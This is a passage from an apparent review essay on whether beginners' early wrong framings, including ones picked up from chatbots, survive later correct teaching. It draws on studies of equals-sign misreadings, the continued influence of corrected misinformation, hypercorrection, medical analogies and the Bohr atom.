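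Someone else might call this a category mistake, because the 5% describes a testing procedure and the student takes it to describe a finding. In that case, the theory would predict that refutation fails. Chi draws her examples from science partly because people there agree on what is correct, and the classification is harder to apply elsewhere. If a chatbot told a beginner that moths turned dark in order to hide from birds, that would be a clearer candidate for a category mistake. It presents natural selection as something the moths did on purpose, and a student could fit many later facts about inheritance into that story.

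If diSessa is right, the chatbot's explanation is one of the student's many separate pieces of knowledge. The student would use it for questions that resemble the original conversation and might reason differently about others. A teacher could also build on it, since a student who already worries about false alarms only needs to ask which group of tests the 5% refers to. The danger would be that the student combines the explanation with other intuitions into a stable wrong account.

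If the coexistence view is right, the student could learn the correct meaning, pass the exam, and still fall back on the chatbot's version when reading a paper quickly. An ordinary exam would not detect this, so to tell the theories apart, researchers would have to test students on the same idea in several settings, with and without time pressure, some time after they were taught the correct meaning.

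### Years of experience and one explanation

This research is hard to apply to chatbots mainly because the wrong ideas it covers seem to come from everyday experience. People push, lift and throw things for years before anyone teaches them about force. The same mistakes about force and heat turn up in primary schools, in universities and in the history of science, which points to shared experience rather than a bad lesson. Chi (2005), in *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, suggests that the tendency to see every process as directly caused may be innate. A framing recently learned from a chatbot doesn't have years of experience or an innate tendency behind it.

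The single-loop model may be a closer match to a wrong idea learned from a chatbot. Nobody can feel where their blood picks up oxygen, so students probably assembled this model from things they had heard, read or seen in diagrams. A textbook passage usually corrected this kind of mistake. If the origin of an idea affects how long it lasts, most wrong framings from a chatbot should be among the easier ones to correct. This is an inference from a few small studies, none of which traced where the students' ideas came from.

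Some evidence points the other way. diSessa mentions a second class that developed a wrong account of warming and cooling during a very similar unit. The students could explain and defend it, and nearly all of them could apply it to several situations. They had formed a stable misconception within a short course, though probably from much older intuitions, and diSessa doesn't claim it lasted for months.

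Potvin gives an example, though not experimental evidence, of a framing that takes hold in seconds. A paragraph of odd remarks about running, birds, rain and rocks makes no sense until the reader learns that it is about a kite. After that, it is almost impossible to read any other way, because "kite" explains every sentence and the reader has no competing explanation. A chatbot's first account of a field can have the same advantage for as long as it fits everything the beginner reads. Experiments that control which account people read first can test how long that advantage lasts.

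A chatbot could do more damage by confirming a wrong idea that experience already suggests, for instance by accepting the premise when a student asks how much heat an object contains. Chi's theory and the coexistence view both predict that such an idea will last. But many students who have never used a chatbot hold it too, so measuring the chatbot's effect would require comparing students who started with the same intuition and differed only in whether a chatbot had confirmed it.

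## Laboratory experiments on whether a first idea blocks a better one

In a laboratory, researchers can give people one idea first, or remind them of an old one, and then see how they handle the next. Researchers studying a real course can rarely control what students believed beforehand. Laboratory experiments are therefore the most direct tests of the fourth step of the worry, that a wrong idea survives correct teaching. None of those described here involved a chatbot, and most took a single session.

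### Sums that get in the way of algebra

Many American children read the equals sign as an instruction to work out the answer. They see it mostly in sums such as 3 + 4 = 7, where the answer is on the right. When asked to complete 8 + 4 = 5 + __, they often add all three numbers and write 17. The right answer is 7, because the equals sign means the two sides have the same value. The children's reading gives the right answer to every ordinary sum, so their early schoolwork doesn't reveal the mistake.

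McNeil and Alibali (2005) argued that children never lose this habit and that it can interfere with mathematics even in educated adults. In their study, some undergraduates who saw such an equation for only a second and a half made the same mistakes as children.

*Continuity in Representation Between Children and Adults* (McNeil, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues, 2010) tested whether a little arithmetic would bring the habit back. In three experiments with 184 undergraduates, some first solved 96 simple additions such as 8 + 4, shown without an equals sign. Others worked out what colour two colours make when mixed, solved small algebra problems such as 8 = 4 + *x*, or had no warm-up. Everyone then saw three equations such as 6 + 8 + 4 = 7 + __ for 1 or 1.5 seconds each.

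| Warm-up | Students who solved at least one equation | Equations (of three) answered by adding every number, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Additions | 24% (21 of 86) | 1.94 |
| Colour mixing | 46% (31 of 68) | 1.66 |
| None | 54% (6 of 11) | 1.36 |
| Small algebra problems | 84% (16 of 19) | 0.68 |

The odds of solving an equation after the additions were less than a fifth of the odds after the other warm-ups. One theory of skill predicts the opposite, because solving these equations requires addition, and faster addition should leave more attention for the rest of the problem. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, since the algebra problems took at least as much effort and used the same numbers. Two of the groups were very small, but the addition and colour groups were large enough to make the main comparison convincing. A fourth experiment, with 74 undergraduates, found that arithmetic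 also lowered accuracy on algebra problems that had no time limit.

These students had learned algebra years earlier, and most undergraduates solve such equations correctly when they have time. Their old reading of the equals sign had therefore not stopped them from learning the right one. But they still had the old reading, and they returned to it in the kind of task where they had first learned it. Potvin's coexistence view predicts this return, which is a milder harm than a failure to learn.

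Other experiments measured learning itself. In *Don't teach me 2 + 2 equals 4*, McNeil measured how good second- and third-graders were at arithmetic and then taught them about equations. She reports that knowing arithmetic operations hindered their learning, but she couldn't assign children to be good or bad at arithmetic, so some other difference between them may have mattered. In *Activation of Operational Thinking During Arithmetic Practice Hinders Learning And Transfer*, Chesney and McNeil (2014) avoided that problem by giving undergraduates new facts to practise, such as the 17 times table. For one group, they replaced the equals sign with words such as "multiplies to". They report that this wording, which encouraged students to think of the sign as an instruction, made them learn less and transfer less to other problems.

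The old habit seems to work by changing what people notice. In *Noticing relevant problem features* (2013), undergraduates who had been thinking about the familiar patterns of arithmetic took in equations less accurately and then solved them less well. Someone who expects the answer to come last may read 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __ as though the equals sign stood at the end. They would then add all four numbers, and adding them carefully would not correct the mistake.

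Notre Dame News' *A mathematical problem that just doesn't add up* describes two studies by McNeil of how children aged 7 to 11 in Pittsburgh and Raleigh performed on these equations. Their performance fell between the ages of 7 and 9, as they gained experience of arithmetic, and improved between 9 and 11. Canadian children showed a similar pattern but Chinese children did not, which suggests that the problem comes from how schools teach arithmetic.

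If so, different practice should prevent it. *Leveraging Technology to Improve Second Graders' Understanding of Equivalence* also traces the habit to traditional arithmetic lessons, and describes an online version of a programme meant to correct it. The original programme introduces the equals sign before any arithmetic, presents sums in unusual layouts, and has children compare and explain problems. In a California trial, researchers randomly assigned 132 second-grade teachers to use either the full programme or only the unusual sums. Pupils who got the full programme did better, so teachers could achieve more than by changing the layout alone. Measuring the effect of the layout by itself would require a comparison with ordinary lessons.

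A conversation with a chatbot gives a learner far less practice than the thousands of sums behind this habit, but the exercises that follow might give a comparable amount. The statistics student who misreads the 5% level and still gets full marks is in much the same position as a child who misreads the equals sign and still gets sums right.

### The same examples in a different order

An early idea can affect later learning even without years of practice. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, 2024) reports experiments in which people who saw the same evidence in different orders learned different concepts. *Bootstrapping* here means building a complicated idea out of simpler ones already learned. *Powering up causal generalization* (Zhao, Bramley and Lucas, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people worked out a rule with several parts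 only if the examples came in a helpful order.

An invented machine shows how this can happen. It multiplies a number by the setting of its red dial, then subtracts the setting of its blue dial. One learner first sees it with the blue dial at zero. It turns 3 into 6 with red at 2, and 3 into 9 with red at 3, so the learner concludes that the red dial multiplies. Then, with red at 2 and blue at 1, it turns 3 into 5. The learner expected 6, so they can easily see that the blue dial subtracted 1.

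A second learner starts with the blue dial in use. With red at 2 and blue at 1, the machine turns 3 into 5. With red at 2 and blue at 2, it turns 4 into 6. Both examples fit a simpler rule, that the red dial adds its setting and the blue dial does nothing. When the machine later turns 3 into 6 with red at 2 and blue at zero, this learner can keep the rule by supposing that the machine adds an extra one whenever the blue dial is off. More examples would contradict this revised rule, but the learner would then have to work out two unknown effects at once while wrong about one of them.

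Zhao, Lucas and Bramley explain their results with a computer model of a learner who can search only a limited number of possible rules. The model stores a useful rule as a single unit and reuses it in longer rules, so a good first rule makes the full answer easier to find. A bad first rule directs the search to the wrong place, which they call *garden-pathing*, after sentences whose opening words lead a reader to expect the wrong structure. The model produces these differences without any assumptions about earlier beliefs or background knowledge.

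In one way, this is better evidence for the worry than the research on the equals sign, because people had held the first idea for only minutes. It also supports Gould's complaint about introductions that leave the foundations until last. A chatbot could tell a beginner only true things, but in an order from which few people would reach the right account.

But people in these experiments had to find the rule from examples, without being told what it was. The second learner in the invented case would probably recover if a teacher said that the red dial multiplies and the blue dial subtracts. The results therefore apply most directly to learners who piece a field together on their own from answers to scattered questions, and less to those who go on to take a course.

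### Corrected information that people keep using

Telling people that an idea is wrong does not always stop them from using it. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) had 81 undergraduates read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. Three of the four groups read that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Two of those groups later read that the closet had in fact been empty, and one of the two then read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags, which pointed to arson. The fourth group read about the rags but never about the paint or gas cylinders.

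Afterwards, the students answered questions that required them to draw conclusions, such as what could have caused the explosions. The researchers counted the answers that relied on the paint and gas.

| What the students read | Answers relying on paint and gas, on average |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas, with no correction | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and evidence of arson | 2.60 |
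| Evidence of arson only | 2.10 |

The plain correction made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who read it could recall it. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. An alternative explanation of the fire brought the number down nearly to the level among students who had never read about the paint and gas. But students given the alternative still mentioned the materials themselves about three times on average, compared with 0.29 times in that group.

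Johnson and Seifert also tested whether people reuse a corrected idea simply because they remember it. In another experiment, with 61 students, one group read that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Most remembered this, but they gave an average of only 1.13 answers that relied on such materials, compared with 3.40 among students who had read about the closet and then the correction. People kept using the idea because it explained the fire. Johnson and Seifert conclude that information is harder to remove the more central it is to an account.

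That conclusion applies directly to framings, which are central by definition. Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021) describe two explanations for it in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*. The first is that readers build a picture of the whole event, and a correction leaves a gap in it. They prefer a complete account that is partly false to an incomplete one. The second is that the old idea stays in memory and competes with the new one, and a central idea competes more strongly because it connects to more of the story.

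The students may also have had good reason to suspect that the correction was the mistaken message. Other messages described thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Paint and gas cylinders explain all three, but an empty closet or a stock of envelopes and pencils explains none of them. A plain correction in a good textbook would rarely give readers such a reason for doubt, because the accepted account of a field usually explains the facts better than the mistake does.

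The size of the effect also varies widely. Kan and colleagues note that in the 1988 study that first used the warehouse story, about 30% of readers kept relying on the corrected information. In Johnson and Seifert's best-known paper, from 1994, over 90% referred to the materials at least once. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) repeated one of the 1994 experiments online with 78 people, and this time a plain correction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas. The results did not settle whether an alternative explanation helped further.

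Most other research does find that offering an alternative helps, as it did consistently in the three studies by Kan and colleagues. Corrections that offered an alternative and also named the error directly sometimes brought people to the level of those who had never seen the false information. By one of their measures, a correction that neither offered an alternative nor named the error had no effect. Naming the error is a form of refutation, which Potvin would avoid with beginners.

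Warnings given in advance help less. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that people who read a detailed description of the continued influence effect before the story relied less on the outdated information, but still relied on it. Reminders that chatbots may make mistakes are far less specific than this description.

These results make the wording of the correction important for the statistics student. If a lecturer says only that 5% is not the chance of a false alarm, the student loses their explanation of what a significance test does and has nothing to replace it with. The lecturer can provide a replacement by adding that 5% is how often a test of a useless drug comes out significant.

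### Errors that people are sure of

Experiments with general-knowledge questions have repeatedly found that people are more likely to correct errors they were sure of than errors they had guessed, even though firmly believed mistakes might seem the hardest to correct. In these experiments, people answer a question, rate how confident they are, see the right answer, and then take the test again. Psychologists call the result the *hypercorrection effect*.

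Surprise appears to cause the hypercorrection effect. In *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect*, Fazio (2010) found that people remembered the source of the feedback better when they had been either confident and wrong or unsure and right. In both cases, the feedback conflicted with what they expected. Fazio also ruled out that a few trick questions had produced the effect.

When someone learns a wrong fact from a confident chatbot, the fluent wording that made the error convincing could also make the correction more memorable. But confident people often know more about the subject, so they have more to connect the correct answer to. A beginner who is confident only because the chatbot sounded sure may benefit less.

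Old errors can also come back. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, asked people science questions and gave them the correct answers. Half retook the test immediately and half a week later. After a week, people were still more likely to have corrected their confident errors than their wrong guesses, but some of the confident errors had returned. The surprise of being wrong strengthens the memory of the right answer without erasing the wrong one. Once that memory fades, a familiar wrong answer may be the first to come to mind.

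Fazio's earlier experiment was more encouraging, because confident errors that people corrected after feedback were still corrected a week later. One possible reason is that giving the right answer once is practice in recalling it. In Duke Today (2012), Duke University's news service, Butler recommends that students practise retrieving the correct information, which he suggests may keep them from falling back on "deeply entrenched false knowledge".

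Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015), in *Feedback Both Helps and Hinders Learning*, found that feedback can help or hinder learners depending on what they already know. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) points out that researchers have mostly studied hypercorrection in laboratories, using trivia. A wrong trivia answer is only a false belief in Chi's sense.

Differences in testing explain much of the contrast with the warehouse fire. In a hypercorrection experiment, the final test repeats the original question, so the correction is the answer. Johnson and Seifert asked new questions, which people answered using whatever account of the fire came to mind. When asked what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of the 61 students in their smaller experiment named the paint and gas, yet about 65% mentioned those materials as real somewhere in their answers. Part of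 the difference is that the story also mentioned a short circuit. Still, a person can give up an idea when asked about it directly and go on using it to answer other questions, so researchers can detect a framing only by asking those other questions.

### Starting from an analogy

A first idea that is not literally true can also help. *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts* (Donnelly and McDaniel, 1993) compared introducing a scientific concept with a traditional literal explanation and with an analogy to something familiar. In four experiments, people then answered multiple-choice questions, some about basic details and some that required inferences.

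People who read the literal explanation did best on the details, while people who read the analogy did best on the inferences. Donnelly and McDaniel varied the presentation to test whether this pattern held. In one experiment, both versions came with a video. In another, only the literal version did, and people who read the analogy still drew better inferences. The pattern was especially strong among people who knew little science.

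Their explanation is that an analogy gives a learner a *schema*, a general pattern of how parts relate. The learner can use what they know about the familiar thing to predict how the new one will behave. A smoke alarm, for example, is a good analogy for a significance test. Suppose the alarm goes off on 5% of the days when there is no fire. A learner can see that if fires are rare, most alarms will be false, even though the rate is still 5%. A student who starts from the alarm understands this point without needing the definition of a p-value, while the student with the false-alarm misreading cannot see it.

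This is evidence for the reply that learners can safely start from something other than the full truth. It also suggests that a simplification should keep the relations between the parts. The analogy does this, although the learner does worse on questions about the details it leaves out. By contrast, a student who misreads the 5% level has the right number and procedure but connects them to the wrong group of findings.

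Donnelly and McDaniel tested whether people understood the concept being taught, but not whether the analogy later interfered with a more advanced lesson. Research on medical teaching has examined that danger.

### From an hour to a course

Laboratory experiments may understate or overstate how firmly a learner would hold a wrong first idea after a term-long course. The wrong idea in an experiment is often a few minutes old, and the participant has not used it in homework, explained it to a friend or built other ideas on it, so a learner on a course may hold it more firmly. But the correction in an experiment can also be weaker than in a course. It may be a single message from a fictional police investigator in a story about a warehouse fire, and readers cannot ask a question or look anything up. A course can return to the same point many times, and its students usually have a reason to care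 whether they get it right.

The results suggest that a student is more likely to recover if someone asks a question that the wrong framing leads them to answer incorrectly, tells them clearly that the answer was wrong, and explains what to think instead. It also helps if they have not yet done many exercises in which the wrong framing gave the right answer. A good statistics course can meet all these conditions in its second week. In a poor one, students may do calculations for months before a question exposes what they think the 5% means, so the surprise that makes confident errors easy to correct would come only after a lot of practice.

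Time alone could make the problem worse or better. The American children got worse at equations for about two years and then improved for two. A researcher who tested them only at ages 7 and 9 would have concluded that schooling was making the problem permanent, while one who tested only adults, with no time limit, would have found almost no problem.

The best hint about longer periods comes from a study that followed children instead of assigning them to conditions. In *Consequences of Individual Differences in Children's Formal Understanding of Mathematical Equivalence*, McNeil, Hornburg and colleagues tracked 112 children from second grade and found that those who understood the equals sign better did better in mathematics later. An early idea about what a symbol means may therefore affect learning in real classrooms over far longer than an hour. But children who grasp the equals sign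 early may also have better teachers, more help at home or a greater liking for mathematics, and this kind of study can't fully separate those advantages from the effect of the idea.

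## Studies of students who were first taught a simplified model

Researchers in medicine and physics have studied whether students who start with a simplified model give it up after a course that should replace it. These studies address the fourth step of the worry, and their results seem at first to conflict. Many medical students still gave a simple, wrong account of heart failure after studying the heart, whereas most physics students moved on from a planetary picture of the atom.

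### Blood vessels as household pipes

In the 1980s, the educational psychologist Rand Spiro worked with Paul Feltovich and Richard Coulson, of Southern Illinois University's medical school, to study how medical students understand difficult ideas. These students have usually met a topic before and now have to understand it well enough to treat patients. The group's main conclusion, in *Cognitive Flexibility Theory* (Spiro, Coulson and colleagues, 1988), is that an introduction can achieve its own goals and still interfere with what students learn next.

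The researchers interviewed students one at a time, for about two hours on each concept. They began by asking which analogies or models the student used, then moved on to open discussion, basic definitions and clinical problems. Because they chose concepts that medical teachers had nominated as important and persistently difficult, the interviews can show how a simplification goes wrong, but not how often this happens in medical teaching as a whole.

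One of these concepts was whatever opposes the flow of blood. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, report that teachers commonly explain it by comparing blood vessels to household plumbing. Water runs through rigid pipes under steady pressure, so the only important opposition is resistance, which depends mainly on the width of the pipe. A simple rule then covers everything:

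flow = pressure difference ÷ resistance.

Two more things oppose the flow of blood. The heart pumps in pulses, so it has to speed the blood up again with every beat, and denser blood takes more effort to speed up. The vessels also stretch, so some of the heart's effort goes into stretching their walls. Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson (1991) explain in *Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding* that both effects use up energy that would otherwise drive the blood forward; they don't block it. The plumbing analogy leaves out both effects because water under steady pressure keeps a constant speed and rigid pipes keep a constant width.

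Students who learned the plumbing analogy knew that blood vessels stretch, and their courses had usually covered all the kinds of opposition to flow. But they interpreted these facts only in terms of resistance, the one kind of opposition in the analogy. They reasoned that a stretchy vessel matters because it can change its width, which changes the resistance. They either ignored the density of blood or confused it with viscosity, the thickness that makes honey hard to pour, because viscosity does affect resistance. Chi's students with the single-loop model similarly reinterpreted the sentence about the lungs to fit their model.

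The plumbing analogy also seems to affect how students understand disease. High blood pressure can involve resistance, stiff vessels, blood volume or hormones, and the mix differs between patients. According to Feltovich and colleagues, students overemphasized resistance and expected cases to be more alike than they are. If the analogy is to blame, a simplification in one lesson distorted the next, as described in the fourth step.

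*Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* describes these errors as common, but the counts are in other papers. It also reports that analogies led to errors even when teachers and textbooks stressed their limits, which suggests that a disclaimer doesn't make a simplification safe. But the researchers did not compare students who had heard such disclaimers with students who hadn't, so the disclaimers may have prevented some errors. The researchers may also have encouraged students to rely on analogies by asking about them first in the interviews.

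More recent research has tested students' understanding of blood flow, but not the effect of the plumbing analogy. Versteeg, van Loon and colleagues (2020), in *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, tested 161 first-year medical students in Leiden, the Netherlands, a few days after a lecture on flow, pressure and resistance. The students answered only about 35% of the questions correctly, where a correct answer also required choosing the right reason. When a vessel narrows to half its area, blood moves twice as fast, because the same volume has to pass through in the same time. One mistake the researchers describe is thinking that the blood slows down, as cars do where a road narrows.

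The students then read an explanation of each answer and got about 58% of a similar set of questions right. Half of them read explanations that also refuted a common misconception, but this made no significant difference. Students corrected 36% to 40% of the errors they had been confident about, compared with 61% to 66% of their other errors.

This pattern is the opposite of the hypercorrection effect. The type of question may explain the difference, because Versteeg and colleagues replaced the original questions with new ones that required students to apply an idea. Their result is closer to what a learner with a wrong framing would face, but they tested students only minutes after the explanations and did not trace the source of the errors.

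### An overstretched heart

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, and it also tends to get bigger. Muscle fibres contract when tiny arms on one set of filaments grip a neighbouring set and pull. A popular explanation for the weakness is that an enlarged heart stretches its fibres so far that the filaments hardly overlap, so many of the arms have nothing to grip.

Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1992), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Application*, explain why it is wrong to think that the heart fails because it gets bigger. The evidence pointed to a failure of activation, the chemical process that supplies energy and sets how many of the small arms inside the muscle fibers pull. The heart gets bigger as a result of the failure.

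The researchers interviewed 28 medical students who had recently studied the heart and circulation. Eighteen (64%) gave overstretching as a cause of heart failure, alone or with other causes. Only clear statements of the idea were counted, so more students may have held it. It was given by 7 of the 14 first-year students and 11 of the 14 second-year students, who had studied the subject further. This could mean that more teaching made the problem worse, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.24 by an exact test).

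Spiro and colleagues traced the mistake to four beliefs.

| What students believed | What physiologists had found |
|---|---|
| The overlap between filaments explains a fibre's strength at every length | Overlap explains why very long fibres are weak, but very short ones are weak because their activation shuts down |
| Heart muscle behaves like the muscles that move the skeleton | Heart fibres suffer damage or break before they reach most of the lengths at which stretching weakens skeletal muscle, and their activation varies |
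| A whole heart behaves like one of its fibres | A heart can take in much more blood with little stretching, and it pumps harder because of activation |
| The heart fails because its fibres stretch too far | Supporting tissue limits the stretching, and the heart lengthens its fibres by adding new units |

Students who hold the third belief overlook some geometry. If the heart's main chamber were a sphere, doubling the volume of blood in it would lengthen the fibres around the chamber by only 26%, because length grows with the cube root of volume (∛2 ≈ 1.26). A student who thinks of the heart as one long fibre may expect it to stretch far more.

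Each belief makes the others easier to accept. A student who thinks that heart muscle works like leg muscle expects an overfilled heart to lose strength. Some textbooks contain a graph that appears to confirm this, because the curve for a whole heart turns down slightly at very large volumes. That downturn comes from laboratory experiments in which the filling destroyed the muscle, but the student can take it as proof that heart and leg muscle are alike. The enlarged hearts of real patients then seem to prove the student right. A student who starts from an enlarged heart and looks for a cause can reason backwards through the same beliefs and conclude that the fibres are overstretched.

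Convenient simplifications in the laboratory and classroom contributed to the mistake. The classic measurements of how stretching affects a muscle come from the hind legs of frogs, because these muscles are large and easy to mount, and the British law protecting laboratory animals did not cover amphibians. Textbooks then used the results for leg muscle to introduce the heart. Many students also thought of the filaments as a rowing crew, which explains the pulling well but not how activation changes from one beat to the next.

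Spiro and colleagues argue that a network of connected false beliefs is harder to correct than any single belief in it. This is plausible, because a student who drops one belief can rebuild it from the others. But they inferred the network from interviews and didn't try to correct it. De Leeuw's pupils usually gave up even the false beliefs on which they had built other beliefs, though a medical student reading quickly before an exam might do worse.

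The students' main textbook gave the correct explanation in its chapter on heart failure and did not mention overstretching there, so at least some students kept or acquired the wrong idea despite a correct source. But their teaching was not consistently correct. The researchers heard the false account from some heart specialists, found it in other textbooks, including one from 1982, and had seen teachers at the medical school pass it on. The assigned textbook also contained a graph with the misleading downturn. Many students may have believed what someone taught them. The heart-failure study is therefore a weak test of whether a wrong idea survives correct teaching, but a good example of how one survives when students learn from both correct and incorrect sources.

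Exams may also have failed to reveal the problem. In another study of students who had just finished this part of the course, the group found no positive correlation between scores on memory tests and on tests of deep understanding or clinical application. Students in the interviews could often discuss activation sensibly when asked about it, but left it out when they explained heart failure. Johnson and Seifert's readers did much the same with the correction about the warehouse fire.

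### Several analogies that correct one another

In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro and colleagues propose that teachers use several analogies rather than give them up, choosing each one to correct a fault in the earlier ones. Their example is how a muscle fibre contracts.

The explanation starts by comparing a muscle to a rowing crew, because the crew gives a good picture of many small arms pulling together. But rowers all move a boat in one direction, while the filaments in a muscle pull towards the middle, so the first correction is to split the crew into two halves that face each other.

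Unlike oars, which slip through water, the arms in a muscle grip something and draw it in. A turnbuckle, a metal sleeve with a threaded rod in each end, illustrates this better. Turning the sleeve draws the rods together without changing the length of any piece. It also illustrates that a fibre can shorten only so far.

The next analogy is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around the fingers in its two ends when someone tries to pull them out. The covering around muscle fibres tightens similarly and limits how far they can stretch. A student who knows this has a direct reason to doubt that heart failure comes from overstretching.

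A galley ship then shows how activation varies. An officer can call on some rowers and rest the others, so the same ship and oars can produce more or less force. Finally, the rowers need food, just as a muscle needs energy. To explain heart failure itself, the researchers suggest comparing the heart to a dying car battery rather than, as students often do, to a balloon that has lost its stretch.

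The turnbuckle has no arms and the finger trap doesn't pull, so students keep the earlier analogies as they learn new ones. The researchers had them combine the pictures and focus on whichever one suited the question. They thought that novices did this easily and understood muscles better as a result, but they had not finished any formal tests when they published the method in 1988.

The 1992 report describes tests of a broader version of the idea, where a computer program showed learners the same cases from several points of view. Those learners applied their knowledge to new problems better than learners who got the same content arranged conventionally. This result supports teaching a difficult subject from more than one angle, but it doesn't support any particular set of analogies.

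### The planetary atom

Most people first picture an atom as a tiny solar system. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model, an electron circles the nucleus at one of a few fixed distances. Erwin Schrödinger's 1926 model replaced the orbits with a probability cloud, which gives the chance of finding the electron at each place around the nucleus.

For hydrogen, the two models give the same energy levels. In electronvolts, a unit of energy suited to atoms, the energy of level *n* is

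*E*ₙ = −13.6 ÷ *n*²,

so the first two levels are −13.6 and −3.4. A student who believes in orbits will therefore get these sums right. The models differ on where the electron is. Bohr's model puts it exactly 0.053 nanometres from the nucleus in the lowest level. In Schrödinger's, that is only the most likely distance, and about two thirds of measurements would find the electron farther out.

In 1992, the German researchers Helmut Fischler and Michael Lichtfeldt advised teachers to avoid Bohr's model, arguing that it stops students from learning the quantum model. They had compared 11 high-school classes that took a new course without Bohr's model with 14 that took a more standard course. The main data came from about 100 students in each group. When asked why atoms are stable, 68% of the students in the new course gave an explanation based on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, compared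 with 7% in the standard course. According to this explanation, confining an electron to a smaller space raises its energy, which stops it from collapsing into the nucleus. The researchers also judged that 67% of the students in the new course had changed their ideas satisfactorily or completely, compared with 2% in the standard course.

In *Why we should teach the Bohr model and how to teach it effectively*, McKagan, Perkins and Wieman (2007) doubt that Bohr's model caused these huge differences. Fischler and Lichtfeldt did not describe the standard course, so any other difference between the courses could be responsible. They also did not explain how they judged whether a student's ideas had changed. For their question about stability, they accepted only one explanation as correct. If the new course emphasised that explanation and the standard course didn't, the result mainly shows that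 students learned what their teachers taught.

McKagan and colleagues also had reasons to keep teaching Bohr's model. Physicists still use it for simple problems, and it lets students see how scientists build a model and then find its faults. Students have also met it at school or in popular culture before university, so a lecturer who avoids it leaves their picture of the atom unchallenged.

To test whether students can move past the model, the researchers studied a modern physics course for engineering students at the University of Colorado over four semesters. The lecturers presented a series of models of the atom in historical order, from solid balls to Schrödinger's cloud, and explained what was wrong with each before moving on. The final exam asked students to describe a hydrogen atom, including how to think about the electron's distance from the nucleus. The question did not mention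 models, so students had to choose one themselves. The researchers recorded which models appeared in 591 answers. Two markers working independently on a sample of the answers eventually agreed 93% of the time.

| Semester | Students who used Schrödinger's model | Students who used only Bohr's model |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2005 | 72% | 23% |
| Spring 2006 | 60% | 29% |
| Autumn 2006 and spring 2007 | 76–80% | 13–16% |

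The first column includes students who also used an older model. The fall from 72% to 60% probably came from a change to the exam. In the first semester, students could only answer a follow-up question with Schrödinger's model, which seems to have reminded them to use it in the main question too. Some students apparently knew Schrödinger's model but didn't think of it without a prompt, as the coexistence view would predict.

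After the first year, the researchers decided that they had taught the models too far apart. Students had learned the older models of the atom, spent about five weeks on waves and Schrödinger's equation, and then returned to the atom with few reminders of those models. Many saw Schrödinger's model as just another use of the equation. From autumn 2006, the course compared his model directly with the earlier ones and explained why it was better. The share of students who used only Bohr's model then fell by roughly half.

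The lecturers had pointed out the faults of Bohr's model from the beginning, yet about a quarter of the students in the first two semesters still used only that model. Telling students that a model is outdated was therefore not enough for everyone. Later students may have done better because of the comparison with Schrödinger's model, but they also had a new instructor and an exam with fewer long questions, which left more time for this one. The researchers argue that extra time shouldn't change which model a student uses. But the experiments on the equals sign suggest that people return to old ideas when they have to hurry, and a longer answer gives a student more chances to mention Schrödinger's model.

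Scores on 23 multiple-choice questions that appeared in all four exams did not differ significantly, which makes it less likely that the later students were simply better. After finishing their study, McKagan and colleagues found two earlier studies with similar results, one of a German secondary-school course and one of a Greek course for teachers. Both courses compared Bohr's model with later ones, and at the end 77% of the German students and 99% of the Greek students drew a quantum model of hydrogen.

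Most of the Colorado students could describe the models but had trouble explaining why each one improved on the last, and some seemed to treat them as lists of features to memorise. The markers recorded which model a student used, not whether the student used it correctly, so the exam is better evidence that students stopped relying on orbits than that they understood the cloud. The result is still encouraging, because thinking of an electron as a tiny planet looks much like one of Chi's category mistakes, which should be hard to correct.

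### What the courses did differently

The physics course and the medical courses differed in ways that could explain why Bohr's model was easier to outgrow.

| | Plumbing analogy | Overstretched heart | Bohr's atom in Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did teachers label it as a model with faults? | Some did | No, some taught it as fact | Yes |
| Did later teaching replace it? | Courses usually covered the missing effects | The main textbook gave the right account, but other sources repeated the false one | Yes, with direct comparisons from autumn 2006 |
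| Did tests expose its failure? | The research interviews did | The research interviews did | The final exam asked where the two models disagree |

Bohr's model also has a well-known replacement that students can picture, while the correct account of heart failure involves many chemical steps, some of which scientists had not yet worked out. A clear alternative may have made it easier for the physics students to give up their old explanation, as in the studies by Kan and colleagues.

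The percentages from the two subjects are not comparable, though. Spiro and colleagues counted any student who clearly stated the false account, even if the student also gave other causes. McKagan and colleagues put students in the "only Bohr" column only if they used no other model. The physics figures would be higher under the rule used in the medical study. The medical students also talked for up to two hours with researchers who were looking for mistakes, while the physics students wrote one exam answer. Similar interviews might have revealed many more physics students who pictured electrons in orbits.

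Neither team of researchers could compare its students with others who had never learned the simplification. The medical researchers had no students who learned about blood flow without the comparison to plumbing, or about the heart without the comparison to leg muscle. Such students might have made the same mistakes or understood even less. McKagan and colleagues wanted to run a course without Bohr's model, but no lecturer in the department would leave it out. They argue that they didn't need such a course, because a model that most students outgrow can't be an obstacle.

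That argument shows that Bohr's model doesn't stop most students from moving beyond it, but not whether it slows them down or holds back the 13–16% who still relied on it alone. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign students to start with or without the simplified model, teach them all the same advanced course, and test them some months later. They would need students who had not already learned the simplified model, and such students would be hard to find for the planetary atom.

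Nearly everyone has seen the planetary model of the atom, so a physics lecturer can plan a lesson around it. A statistics lecturer can do the same with common mistakes, such as the belief that 5% is the chance of a false alarm. But if a chatbot gives one student an unusual framing in a private conversation, the lecturer has no reason to compare it with the correct account unless the student brings it up or gets a course question wrong because of it.

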